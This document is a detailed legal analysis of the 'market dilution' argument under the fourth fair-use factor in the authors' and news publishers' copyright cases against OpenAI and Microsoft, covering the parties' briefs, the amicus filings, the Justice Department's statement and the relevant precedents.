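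The tweet is embarrassing for OpenAI but is weak evidence of dilution. Sequels that use Martin's characters and continue his plot would probably be derivative works, which copyright already lets him control. A model-generated ending to his series would copy his protected expression, whereas dilution concerns harm from fantasy novels that copy none of it. Gogineni's remark about economic disruption is more useful to the plaintiffs because it covers authors in general.

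Nelson distinguishes two Second Circuit decisions that allowed mass scanning of books, *Google Books* and *HathiTrust*. The defendants in those cases built search tools, which showed people where words appeared but gave them no "meaningful experience of the expressive content" of a book. He is right that a search index doesn't substitute for a novel. This gives Judge Stein a reason not to treat those decisions as controlling, but it doesn't establish that copying books to build a tool that writes novels is not fair use.

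Nelson's own argument under factor one creates another difficulty for him. He says the defendants need a justification for copying these particular books and have none, because they accept that they could build a working general-purpose model without *A Game of Thrones*. The news plaintiffs make the same argument about their articles, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). But if OpenAI could have built much the same model without the plaintiffs' work, it could presumably have flooded the market with much the same books.

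The authors can avoid this problem by arguing that a model may not need novels to recommend a park or write computer code, but may need them to write good fiction. This distinction is coherent, and Nelson seems to have it in mind when he says that OpenAI wanted books for the quality of their prose. The dilution claim then depends on how much copyrighted books, as opposed to public-domain or licensed ones, improved the models' fiction.

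### Scale and speed

Nelson answers Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren by arguing that language models are machines that can generate endless content with little effort and cost, and "are not children learning how to read and write". He calls Alsup's view of factor four too narrow and quotes Chhabria's warning that courts should not ignore a new kind of harm just because it has not come up before.

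*Kadrey* is the only authority he cites for treating scale as decisive, and it doesn't bind Judge Stein. He could have made more of *Texaco*, which he cites on other points. The Second Circuit said there that it was ruling on systematic copying by a company, not on a single researcher who copies an article for her own use. So the court has accepted that an activity's scale can affect whether it is fair, although every one of Texaco's photocopies contained the journal's own text.

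The size of the loss also matters under *Google Books*, where the Second Circuit said that some lost sales are not enough and that the effect on the market must be "meaningful or significant". The court treated the kind of loss as a separate question, saying that copyright does not protect an author from losing a sale to someone who only wanted a fact from her book. The authors have a good answer on size if their evidence holds up, but they need another argument to show that the loss is of a kind copyright protects against.

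### The incentive to write

To argue that dilution counts, the author plaintiffs rely on the purpose of copyright. Nelson describes factor four as "a simple question": what happens to the incentive to write books if developers can routinely use them without paying? He quotes Judge Leval's statement in *Google Books* that copyright is a commercial right meant to protect authors' ability to profit. He argues that if would-be novelists don't write because they can't earn enough, the public eventually loses books, whatever it gains from ChatGPT in the short term.

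Leval's sentences are more specific than this use of them suggests. He wrote that authors profit from "the exclusive right to merchandise their own work", and that the law encourages them by giving them "exclusive control over copying". A rival who sells a different novel doesn't interfere with either right. The authors can fairly reply that OpenAI did interfere with their control over copying when it copied their books whole. A court would then have to decide whether to measure the harm of that copying by all its consequences for authors' incomes or only by the sales that copies replace. *Google Books* doesn't settle this, because the search tool in that case didn't generate new text.

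Copyright law also tolerates some damage to incentives. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy thousands of listings from a rival's telephone directory because nobody owns facts, even though this made compiling directories less rewarding. So a loss of incentive isn't automatically a copyright harm, and the plaintiffs have to explain why the loss from dilution should be.

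Nelson's best-sounding support is the Internet Archive case, in which the Second Circuit warned of a "dearth of creative activity" if people could get books for free. He predicts the same result if AI-produced books drown out human authors. The comparison is loose because the Internet Archive's readers could get an author's own book without paying her, whereas a large supply of AI-written novels would give the public more books to read, though fewer written by people.

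The authors' brief does not develop one possible response to this. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when a computer scientist tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. One could argue that the law is meant to encourage human writing in particular, so a large supply of machine writing doesn't make up for less human writing. The argument is weaker for novels that people write with a model's help, and many of the new books may be like that.

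The authors' case depends most on the proposition that a loss counts under factor four simply because it discourages writing, which no Supreme Court or Second Circuit decision holds. They need it because the statute's wording, the widespread-conduct question and the scale of AI writing don't by themselves distinguish dilution from losses that copyright law doesn't cover.

### Competition as a purpose of the copying

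The authors also rely on competition under factor one, the purpose and character of the use. Chhabria and Alsup both found training transformative, but Nelson says neither judge had evidence that the developer set out to compete with authors. He cites a footnote in *Kadrey* suggesting that factor one would favour authors if a developer designed its model to write competing books, even books not substantially similar to the originals. He says OpenAI's internal documents and Gogineni's statements show that OpenAI did this.

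Persuading a judge that OpenAI's main purpose was to replace authors could help the plaintiffs on factor one and also on factor four. Chhabria thought Meta's use was so transformative that the authors suing it needed to win decisively on factor four. A judge who accepted the plaintiffs' account of OpenAI's purpose would presumably require less.

Nelson relies mainly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court called substitution copyright's "bête noire". The Court held that the foundation's licensing of a Warhol portrait of Prince to a magazine had much the same purpose as licensing Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of him. As Nelson says, the case makes competition relevant to factor one. But Warhol had based his portrait on Goldsmith's photograph, and the magazine used the portrait in place of the photograph. A legal thriller from ChatGPT has the same purpose as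 one of Grisham's without using any of his text, and people use the model for many things besides writing thrillers.

Nelson's reading of *Bartz* is less persuasive. He quotes Alsup as finding that Anthropic's models did not train on books to "supplant them". But Alsup's full sentence contrasts replicating or supplanting books with an effort "to turn a hard corner and create something different", so he saw writing a new book as the opposite of supplanting an old one. Evidence that OpenAI wanted its models to write good new fiction might not have changed Alsup's mind, since he already accepted that customers wanted this from Claude.

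### What the defendants would have to disprove

Dilution is difficult to prove, so it matters a lot who bears the burden of proof. Nelson quotes the Second Circuit, which said in the Internet Archive case that a defendant must show its use "does not compete in the relevant market". He adds that authors do not need sales figures to answer a defendant's evidence, because the court in that case relied on logical inference. On this view, OpenAI would lose factor four unless it could show that AI-written books don't take sales from human-written ones.

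The Internet Archive lent people free copies of the publishers' books, which plainly competed with paid copies. OpenAI used the plaintiffs' works to train a model. The dispute is over whether competition from the model's later output counts as competition from that use, so a rule about the burden of proof can't settle it. Chhabria put the burden on Meta too, but still refused to infer dilution without evidence.

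The New York authors do offer evidence. Nelson says it is undisputed that AI-written books are "competing at the highest levels of sales". He cites researchers who found a surge of new titles after ChatGPT's release, and others who found AI-generated books at the top of the Kindle rankings in several genres. The public version of the memorandum omits the share of new books that his side attributes to AI. Albanese reports that in October Judge Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike.

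Under Chhabria's "any evidence" standard, the authors may have enough evidence to defeat OpenAI's motion. But in their own motion, they seek a ruling without trial that training on their books was not fair use. To win that, they would need evidence so clear that no reasonable jury could side with OpenAI.

### The news publishers' argument

Unlike the authors, the news plaintiffs mainly complain that people get their news from a chatbot and so don't need to visit the publisher's site. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) quotes their motion, which uses a remark by Microsoft's lead counsel that the advantage of AI chatbots over a list of links is that "they are actually designed to answer your question". On this account, a single answer replaces a visit to a particular article, so the harm doesn't depend on AI output flooding the market.

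According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue in the 76-page brief they filed against the defendants' motions on 23 October that OpenAI and Microsoft used their articles for the same purpose they do, to deliver news to readers. They make this argument about both training and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches articles in response to a question and bases its answer on them.

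This fits existing law more easily than dilution does. A court can compare an answer with its source article and decide how much of the reporter's wording the answer contains. But if the answer contains only facts, the publishers don't own those facts, even if they call the answer a substitute.

Dilution in the strict sense has also come up in the news cases. In September 2025 The New York Times and other publishers asked the court to make OpenAI hand over documents about "pink slime" sites, which imitate real news outlets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025), the publishers said that generative AI had caused these sites to proliferate, and that they flood the market with poor articles and divert readers and revenue from reputable publishers. The complaint is similar to the novelist's about AI-written romances. A fake local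 paper may compete with the *Chicago Tribune* for readers and advertisers without copying any of its stories.

The two groups of plaintiffs also treat *Kadrey* differently. Axios reports that the Times wants Judge Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit rather than recent lower court rulings, while the authors quote *Kadrey*, one of those rulings, throughout their argument on dilution. The Times's reason is obvious, since the developers won on training in both *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. Kang notes that the law firm Susman Godfrey represents the authors and is also one of the firms representing the Times. The difference therefore probably reflects the needs of the two cases rather than a disagreement about the law.

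### How many supporting briefs discuss the theory

By the count Kang reports, at least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss dilution. Only 27 support the defendants or neither party, so at least 17 of the 29 that support the plaintiffs must discuss it. A group can support the plaintiffs without endorsing the dilution argument. It may object only to the pirated downloads, the loss of licence fees or the idea that training is transformative.

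A well-known name on the plaintiffs' side is therefore poor evidence of support for the dilution theory, because a supporter could want OpenAI to lose for other reasons. Hendrix lists the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the filmmaker Ken Burns and Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, among those who joined briefs for the plaintiffs. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) adds a group of copyright law professors and, less predictably, a group of AI start-ups.

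### Publishers: lost visibility and lost licences

The Association of American Publishers argues dilution. It filed jointly with the Independent Book Publishers Association; STM, which represents scientific, technical and medical publishers; and the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), which sells licences on behalf of publishers. In a passage that Kang quotes, they warn that publishers may lose "revenues and market visibility" to a flood of AI-generated books built on publishers' works.

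Lost visibility is slightly different from the loss in the authors' main example, where a reader buys an AI-written romance instead of a human one. A reader who would have preferred the human book may never find it among thousands of others. Chhabria counted this as part of dilution, and it may be a serious problem for new writers. But it is harder to describe as substitution, because the reader may buy nothing, and what she sees depends a lot on how Amazon ranks and filters books.

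The publishers put at least as much emphasis on licences. Albanese quotes their argument that an overly broad fair use defence would "displace the market mechanisms Congress established" and replace negotiated payment with free use. The CCC has a direct interest in this. The Second Circuit had the CCC's photocopying licences in mind when it ruled against Texaco in 1994, and the CCC now offers licences for AI. Nelson, who points this out, counts more than 120 publicly disclosed agreements between content providers and AI companies, and says that AI companies have committed well over $1 billion to using books in training or to compensating for past use.

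Licensing and dilution are separate harms. A developer that paid every publisher in the country could still sell a model that writes ten thousand romances a week. The remedy connects the two harms. Music Business Worldwide sums up Chhabria's position as treating a model's output as evidence that the developer should have paid for the works used to train it. Dilution may appeal to publishers partly for this reason. A claim for lost training fees can be criticized as circular. Lost book sales are a loss whether or not anyone owed a fee, so they could supply the independent harm that the licensing argument lacks.

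The publishers' groups used the same combination in California earlier in 2026. In *Concord*, the Association of American Publishers, STM, the Authors Guild and the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for news publishers, objected that Anthropic's product generates content that "displaces the works it has taken", according to STM. The Authors Guild says their factor four argument was about harm to several markets. In the Mosaic case that August, three of the four groups emphasized that Congress had chosen licensing and voluntary exchange as the way to encourage new works, according to the News/Media Alliance.

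The Copyright Alliance's New York brief gives licensing clear priority over dilution. The heading of its section on market harm begins with the "robust licensing markets" for AI training, and none of the brief's headings mentions dilution. That section cites *Texaco* and reports of deals between Getty Images and Perplexity, The New York Times and Amazon, and Warner Music and Stability AI. The Copyright Alliance supports the plaintiffs but, on this evidence, is not a leading advocate of dilution. Its caution is understandable. Both California judges rejected the licensing argument, but the Second Circuit has a precedent supporting it and none supporting dilution.

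### The unions and a prediction about Amazon

SAG-AFTRA, which represents performers, and the two Writers Guilds, which represent screenwriters, filed a joint brief. It quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that as the company's models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more about OpenAI "substituting for them on Amazon" (quoted in Kang). Nelson attributes a similar admission, made just before GPT-3's release in May 2020, to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy.

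The prediction is useful because it describes dilution exactly. The employee expected authors to lose sales to new books, in the genres Chhabria thought most exposed, and linked the loss to improvements in the models. The prediction also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. But it doesn't establish that copyright law counts those lost sales, or that they were in fact lost. It is also about novels on Amazon, whereas the unions' members mostly write or perform for film and television, where a script needs a producer before it can reach an audience.

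### Open Markets and unfair competition

The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly, filed in support of the news plaintiffs. According to Kang, it argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. This avoids a weakness in the authors' argument. Supporters of dilution have to explain why copyright should protect anyone from competition, and their opponents can present them as enemies of a free market. Open Markets can say that it wants competition and that OpenAI is competing unfairly by taking for free what an honest rival would have to produce or buy.

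American law has recognized this sort of wrong before, though not as copyright infringement. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a news agency competed unfairly when it took the Associated Press's reports and sold them to its own customers, even though nobody owned the facts in them. The comparison suits news publishers, who have the most trouble claiming to own what their readers want. Federal copyright law has since displaced most such claims, and the Second Circuit allows only a narrow version for time-sensitive news.

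The loss from unfair advantage is also different from the loss from dilution. If OpenAI's wrong was to avoid a cost that its competitors pay, the natural measure of the harm is the price of a licence. A publisher could make that complaint even if no AI-written article had ever taken a reader from it. A licensed developer, meanwhile, could flood the market with articles without doing anything that Open Markets would call unfair.

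## Why do OpenAI, the US government and other briefs say dilution does not count?

OpenAI's main answer to the dilution argument doesn't depend on how much income novelists lose to AI-written books. In its motion against the authors, OpenAI argues that factor four counts a loss only when readers get the plaintiff's own protected expression from the defendant. On that reading, a new novel that contains none of that expression can't cause such a loss, whether a person or an AI wrote it. OpenAI also denies that the authors have lost any sales, but says Judge Stein doesn't need to consider the evidence.

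The US Department of Justice, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Authors Alliance and several technology groups take the same side, though not always for the same reasons. They set out some of their arguments most fully in briefs they filed in *Mosaic*, the California case in which authors are suing over other models. Ninth Circuit precedents bind the judge in *Mosaic* but not Judge Stein. This difference matters most for the precedents on competition.

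### Loss caused by the author's own expression

OpenAI takes its rule partly from William Patry, who wrote one of the standard treatises on copyright and became Google's senior copyright counsel in 2006. Patry accepts that a book may sell fewer copies because someone took its ideas, researched facts or general style. He says courts should ignore those losses because the harm "must be caused by the use of expression". OpenAI relies mainly on four decisions that bind Judge Stein, one from the Supreme Court and three from the Second Circuit.

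*Campbell* was about 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", which used the song's opening line and bass riff. OpenAI argues that dilution doesn't count by quoting the Supreme Court's remark that the "only harm" that matters is "the harm of market substitution". Judge Chhabria relied on the same remark to conclude that dilution does count. *Campbell* doesn't settle which of them is right, because the parody contained part of Orbison's song and the Court had no reason to say whether a work that contains none of the original could substitute for it.

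One part of *Campbell* does help OpenAI a little. The Court wanted evidence of whether 2 Live Crew had hurt the market for an ordinary, non-parody rap version of the song. That would be a derivative work, which the song's owner has the right to license. So the Court was asking about a market that copyright already gave the owner, whereas a novelist has no right to license other people's novels.

*Google Books* is closer to dilution. The Second Circuit imagined a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, searches Google's scans, and finds the year, 1921, in a snippet from a 1981 biography. She no longer needs the biography, so its author may lose a sale, but the court said this loss generally wouldn't count because she had taken only a historical fact. Google had copied the whole book to provide that snippet, so in the Second Circuit some substitution doesn't count even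 when it follows from copying. Chhabria moved too quickly from saying that readers would choose AI-written books instead to saying that factor four covers the loss.

The authors can answer that the student wanted a fact, which anyone may supply, while someone who buys a romance wants the writing. They say OpenAI's models write well because OpenAI copied their books. That difference between the cases is real, but copyright gives an author rights in her own sentences, not in good writing generally, and a reader who enjoys a model's sentences has not received hers. The reasoning in *Google Books* favours OpenAI, although the case doesn't decide the question because Google's tool wrote nothing.

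In *HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries pooled their scanned books in a database. Users could search for a word and see which pages of a book contained it, but could not see any of the text. The Second Circuit said that economic harm from a transformative use "does not count", because such a use by definition isn't a substitute for the original. Read literally, this reasoning would end the dispute as soon as Judge Stein found training transformative.

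The sentence probably isn't a complete rule. If it were, factor four would never matter once a court had found a use transformative. But the same court went through factor four at length in *Google Books* a year later. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), it found a searchable archive of television clips somewhat transformative and still ruled against fair use, largely because of the harm to Fox. That harm came from clips of Fox's own programmes, so the case doesn't support dilution, but it shows that the court didn't treat *HathiTrust* as a reason to skip factor four. The Copyright Alliance goes further and argues that *Warhol* has undermined the fair use decisions the defendants rely on.

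*NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004) has wording that both sides could use. NXIVM, which sold self-improvement courses, sued a critic for publishing reports that quoted its confidential course manual. The Second Circuit said the relevant effect was "the effect of defendants' use of that expression on plaintiffs' market", not the effect of the critic's work as a whole. People who read the reports might decide not to take the course, but because of the criticism, not because they had read the manual for free.

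*NXIVM* and Patry both refer to the *use* of expression, while OpenAI's rule is about new works that "do not reproduce" it. The difference did not matter in *NXIVM*, because the critic used the manual by printing parts of it. But the developer of a language model can use a novel without printing any of it. If training uses the novel's expression, as the authors say, then sales lost to books that people write with the model are arguably an effect of that use. OpenAI replies that training extracts only "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns", so on its account even the training copy used nothing the authors own. This is hard to reconcile with the two California rulings, which both accepted that developers value books for their creative expression.

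The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) avoids this dispute by focusing on what the public sees. It quotes *Google Books*, where the court looked for "widespread revelation of sufficiently significant portions of the original". Training reveals nothing to the public, and a finished model seldom shows much of any book. The test is clear and comes from a binding decision, but the Second Circuit wrote it for a service that displayed excerpts from books and didn't have to consider whether copying could do harm in other ways. The Third Circuit has since ruled for Thomson Reuters even though Ross's users never saw a headnote.

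### Losing readers to a lawful rival

Authors have always lost readers to other people's new books, and copyright has never stopped it. According to Kang, Authors Alliance argues in its brief that dilution is "ordinary competition" and that factor four does not reach "new works that compete for the same readers". The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (3 December 2026) makes the same objection in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement".

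*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in *Mosaic*, gives a longer version of EFF's *Bridgerton* example. In this version, the developer has trained its model on one of Julia Quinn's novels. The two groups say the only copyright question is whether a particular new romance is substantially similar to one of hers, and that the answer "does not depend on how the works were created". If it isn't similar, they say, she has no right to compensation.

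The groups worry that if dilution counted, authors would use factor four to get protection that the rest of copyright law denies them. Courts refuse to protect *scènes à faire*, the stock elements that a genre more or less requires. In a Regency romance, these might include a ball where the duke snubs the heroine. If Quinn could count every romance that took a reader from her as harm, she would have a sort of claim on the genre.

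Quinn's lawyers would reply that she would be suing the developer for copying her novel, not the people who wrote the new romances, and that her lost sales would bear on whether that copying was fair. Other writers could still use the duke and the ball. This is a good answer to the charge that dilution would give anyone ownership of a genre, but a weaker justification for making the developer pay. If competition from lawful books makes the training unlawful, the developer has to pay or stop because of those books, and Quinn benefits from a kind of competition she had no right to prevent.

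OpenAI says that many appeals courts, "including the Second Circuit", have refused to let owners use copyright against general competition. None of the four cases it lists there is from the Second Circuit. *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Bleem* are from the Ninth Circuit, and *Triangle v. Knight-Ridder* is from the Fifth. Judge Stein may follow them if he finds them persuasive.

*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) is the most useful of the four. Accolade copied Sega's game code to work out what made a cartridge run on Sega's Genesis console, and then wrote its own games for the console. These competed with Sega's games, but the Ninth Circuit allowed the copying, saying that an attempt to shut out rivals "runs counter to the statutory purpose of promoting creative expression". OpenAI says that it, like Accolade, copied other people's works as an intermediate step and ended up with something that helped make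 new creative works. *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed by three technology industry groups in *Mosaic*, quotes *Sega* to show that copying may help a company "enter the market for works of the same type".

Chhabria pointed out that Accolade used only functional code in *Sega*, and the authors add two more distinctions. The Ninth Circuit noted that a customer might easily buy both companies' games, so it wasn't dealing with a serious loss. It also observed that players choose a game for what they experience on the screen, none of which Accolade seemed to have copied. The authors say OpenAI, by contrast, copied exactly what readers value in a book. The Copyright Alliance likewise tells Judge Stein that the reverse-engineering cases are distinguishable.

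In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the defendant sold a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Its engineers repeatedly copied the console's built-in software while developing the program, but the finished product contained none of it. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony might sell fewer consoles but called Connectix "a legitimate competitor". The case is further from dilution than *Sega* because Sony's main loss was in sales of a machine, whereas the authors say they are losing sales of the copyrighted works themselves.

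*Sony v. Bleem* (2000) involved another program for playing PlayStation games, but the appeal was only about Bleem's advertisements, which used screenshots from Sony's games to compare picture quality. The court reasoned that any sales Sony lost would be due to the program, not the screenshots. In *Triangle* (1980), a Miami newspaper had shown a cover of *TV Guide* in advertisements for its own television booklet, and the Fifth Circuit reasoned the same way.

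OpenAI quotes *Bleem* and *Triangle* for the principle that a loss doesn't count if it comes from a rival work that does not "in any way make use of plaintiff's copyrighted material". That describes the television booklet in *Triangle*, but it doesn't obviously describe GPT-4, because the authors' complaint is that OpenAI used their books to build it. The two decisions therefore add little to OpenAI's case, since they rest on a fact that the parties here dispute.

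EFF and Chamber of Progress cite a Second Circuit case, *Infinity Broadcasting v. Kirkland* (1998), in which the court said that factor four is concerned with defendants who take over a market that "properly belongs to the copyright-holder". Kirkland relayed radio broadcasts to his customers by telephone, and the court ruled against him. The court's phrase fits the defendants' argument, but it doesn't define where an owner's market ends.

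### Books that people write with a machine

EFF and Chamber of Progress argue that "AI-generated" books are mostly books that people write with AI's help, which answers a possible objection that *Sega* protects human competitors and a language model isn't one. Someone has to have an idea, put it into prompts and keep going until the result is right. They report that the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 such works, which suggests that it sees human authors behind them.

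CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice say that *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which held that only a human can be an author under US copyright law, concerned who counts as the author of a model's output, not whether a developer may copy books to train the model. They are right that *Thaler* doesn't settle the fair use question, but their wider point about human creativity depends on how people use the models. A novelist who spends six months working through her plot with a chatbot is clearly an author, while someone who has a model write forty romances overnight and uploads them unread has contributed very little. The Authors Guild worries most about books produced in the second way.

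EFF and Chamber of Progress also object that dilution would hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers make. Copyright law already has separate rules on when a company is responsible for what others do with its product, and those rules do not favor plaintiffs. In *Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable merely for providing a service to the public while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. On this view, it would be odd to excuse a company for its customers' infringing works but count their lawful works against it.

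The authors are suing OpenAI for copies that OpenAI made. The objection would be a good one if they were suing over what customers write. Courts judging a defendant's own copying consider what other people will do as a result. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit asked whether members of the public could piece together enough snippets to avoid buying a book. *Cox* would matter more if the authors tried to hold OpenAI liable for a user's infringing sequel to *A Game of Thrones*.

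### Whether more of the same loss can count

OpenAI answers the argument from scale by saying that if the law disregards a kind of loss, a larger amount of it doesn't count either. It cites *Campbell*'s example of the lethal parody and quotes Patry, who calls the dilution theory "nuts".

*Google v. Oracle* also supports OpenAI. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code so that programmers who knew Java could write apps for Android phones, and Android had earned it tens of billions of dollars. The Supreme Court still found that factor four favoured Google. As CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice point out, the Court told judges to look at "not just the amount but also the source of the loss". The Copyright Alliance says this case is distinguishable too. One difference is that the Court considered the Java code to be further from the core of copyright than most programs, which get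 less protection than novels.

OpenAI is right that size alone can't make an irrelevant loss relevant. But Chhabria didn't say it could. He thought that losing readers to similar books had always counted a little, so a million small losses may add up to a large one. OpenAI thinks such losses never counted, however many there are, and their number doesn't settle which view is right.

Past decisions don't fully settle it either. The Second Circuit dismissed the student's lost purchase in *Google Books* because of what she took, which supports OpenAI. In *Sega*, the Ninth Circuit gave both kinds of reason, saying that Sega's loss was probably small and that competition was no ground for complaint anyway. No earlier cases were decided on indirect substitution, but that could be because it was always too small to matter or because it was never relevant.

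A more ambitious version of the scale argument is that cheap machine writing changes the kind of harm. Copyright can let novelists compete freely because a rival also has to spend a year or two writing her book. Both need readers to pay, and the law helps both by forbidding copies. But a person with a language model can put out a novel in an afternoon and may need only a handful of sales to make it worthwhile. If many people do this, writers who need a year's income from a book may give up, even though no one has copied them. The rule that lets rivals compete would then no longer serve its purpose of getting books written.

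This is the best reason to treat scale as more than a matter of quantity, but it is as much an argument about what the law should be as about what the law is. EFF and Chamber of Progress reply with the history of photography. Portrait painters feared the camera, which could make thousands of pictures in the time they took to make one, but EFF says that portrait painting revived. The example shows that large, sudden competition from a machine isn't new and that early predictions of ruin can be wrong. But nobody had to copy a painting to build a camera, so the painters had no copyright claim in which their losses could matter.

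The Department of Justice says new technology doesn't justify new copyright principles, and that any such change is for Congress. EFF and Chamber of Progress say the same and cite the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on video recorders. But the Department also quotes a 1976 House of Representatives report that somewhat weakens this argument and could also support Chhabria's ruling. According to the report, Congress did not want to freeze fair use, "especially during a period of rapid technological change", and courts must be free to adapt it.

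The Department also answers the authors' argument that a judge must consider what would happen if every developer trained on books without paying. It accepts that the question can be relevant, but says the resulting competition must come from the specific use the court is judging and involve works similar enough to the original to substitute for it.

### Human writers who learned by copying

Authors Alliance warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", in a passage Kang quotes. Most writers learn from books they later compete with, and some make copies as they learn.

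EFF and Chamber of Progress give the example of the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik, who told Congress in 2014 that she learned her craft by writing fan fiction, which uses characters and settings from other people's books, films or games. She later published her own fantasy novels, and someone who wants a book about dragons might choose one of hers over one by a writer she learned from. The two groups say that on the plaintiffs' theory, this competition would have counted against her fan fiction. They make the point about factor one, where the *Mosaic* authors also argue that the models' output competes with them, but it applies at least as well to factor four.

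The Department of Justice uses Joan Didion as its example. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The Department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Didion "should have incurred liability to Hemingway every time she published a piece". The example is well chosen because Didion copied protected text word for word to learn to write.

But it overstates what Chhabria's logic requires. She would have needed a fair use defence only for her typing. Her later books would be relevant as evidence of how the typing affected Hemingway's market, not as new infringements. Chhabria counted indirect substitution only when the harm was substantial, and one more good writer of short sentences would not have reduced Hemingway's sales much, so Chhabria would easily have found her typing fair. OpenAI makes a simpler version of the point by noting that the plaintiffs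 admit other books inspired their own, but a writer who only reads a book hasn't copied it and doesn't need a fair use defence.

The worry is more serious for institutions than for individuals. Suppose a university copies modern short stories for every student on a large writing course, and the course's graduates come to dominate the magazines. Section 107 lists teaching among the purposes that may be fair, but if dilution counts, an author whose story was copied could still argue that competition from the graduates harms her under factor four. She would probably lose on the amount of harm, but the university would have to produce evidence about the market for short stories.

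Chhabria's theory has a similar problem with research. Historians use Google Books to find sources, and some of them then write books that compete with the ones Google scanned. Nobody treated those new histories as a harm of the project, and most people would call them a benefit. On Chhabria's theory, they count as harm under factor four, though there are too few of them to matter. That is a strange way to describe a scholar's use of a library catalogue, and I think it best illustrates why the defendants' side wants a rule about the kind of loss.

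The plaintiffs again answer that OpenAI's models are not students and that no school or library could flood a market. This is persuasive as a prediction of how courts would rule, since a judge who counts only very large losses would not rule against a writing course. But it leaves scale as the only difference between the course and OpenAI's models.

CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice add that the harm from dilution is also not limited to authors whose books were copied. A flood of AI-written romances would hurt a novelist whose books no developer had copied just as much as one whose books were in the training data. The first novelist has no copyright claim, so the groups conclude that the second is not really complaining about the use of her book.

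### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The Department of Justice filed its statement on 1 September 2026, three days before the parties moved for summary judgment. This date comes from the court's stamp on the copy reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), though some accounts give a later one. Federal law lets the Department inform any court of the government's interests without asking permission, so the statement is not one of the 56 amicus briefs. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says it appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases.

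The Department openly gives policy reasons for its position, saying that it wants the United States to lead the world in AI and that an unfavourable ruling would help foreign rivals. It also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that the fees would work as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It directs its arguments at The New York Times but says they apply to book authors too. The arguments cover only training, and the Department does not defend OpenAI's downloads from pirate sites.

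The Department says that training a model and producing text with it are separate uses that a court has to judge individually. It relies on *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court examined one licence to one magazine and said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not for another. The Second Circuit also looked separately at the search tool, the snippets and the libraries' copies in *Google Books*. Training alone shows the public nothing, so it can't replace a book. If a user later gets the model to reproduce part of a book, the copyright owner can sue over that.

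The Department's main criticism of *Kadrey* is that Chhabria "collapsed" training and output into "a single continuous use" and then defined substitution so broadly that any book in the same genre could qualify. It therefore calls his application of factor four "deeply flawed" and argues that harm from future output is "simply not relevant" to whether training is fair.

Training and output are harder to separate than the Department suggests. To argue that training is transformative, it points out that the finished model can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. Under factor four, it counts the stories, songs and film scripts that people may write with a model as public benefits of training. Both arguments rely on the model's output. If useful output counts in favour of training, the Department needs a reason why harmful output can't count against it, and *Warhol* doesn't provide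 one. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit considered what the scans allowed the public to see before it approved the scanning.

Others on the same side don't separate the stages so strictly. OpenAI argues that its downloading and training were parts of a single transformative use. Sag, in his own brief, says courts should measure transformativeness by the outputs a model produces under realistic conditions.

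The Department's second argument is that, even if a court considers output, a new article or novel that isn't substantially similar to the plaintiff's can't cause the kind of harm that factor four covers, because nobody owns a genre. It cites an article by Edward Lee, a law professor who told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025 that he disagreed with Chhabria's dicta on dilution (Lee 2025). This argument is essentially OpenAI's, and it is the stronger of the two because it would defeat a dilution claim however a court divided up the uses.

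One of the Department's smaller criticisms of *Kadrey*, that Chhabria adopted the theory "without the benefit of briefing", is unfair because Meta had argued the point, even though the plaintiffs hardly did. Sag stresses this criticism on his website.

### Two official views of the same words

The Justice Department and the Copyright Office read the same sentence of the statute and reach opposite conclusions about dilution. The Office bases its view on the breadth of the word "effect", while the Department relies on the limits of what copyright protects.

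The two agree that lawful training doesn't by itself make a model's output lawful. They differ over whether a publisher can show harm that counts under factor four if it can't point to any copied sentences in the output.

In a footnote, the Department calls the Office's reasoning "threadbare" and says the Office ignored the cases on separate uses and on which losses count. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an earlier article by Lee, also criticizes the Office for finding harm in new works simply because they share a genre with the old ones. These are fair criticisms of the report, which the Office wrote with little case law to draw on. The Department adds that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights who issued the report, is contesting her removal, but that dispute has no bearing on whether she was right.

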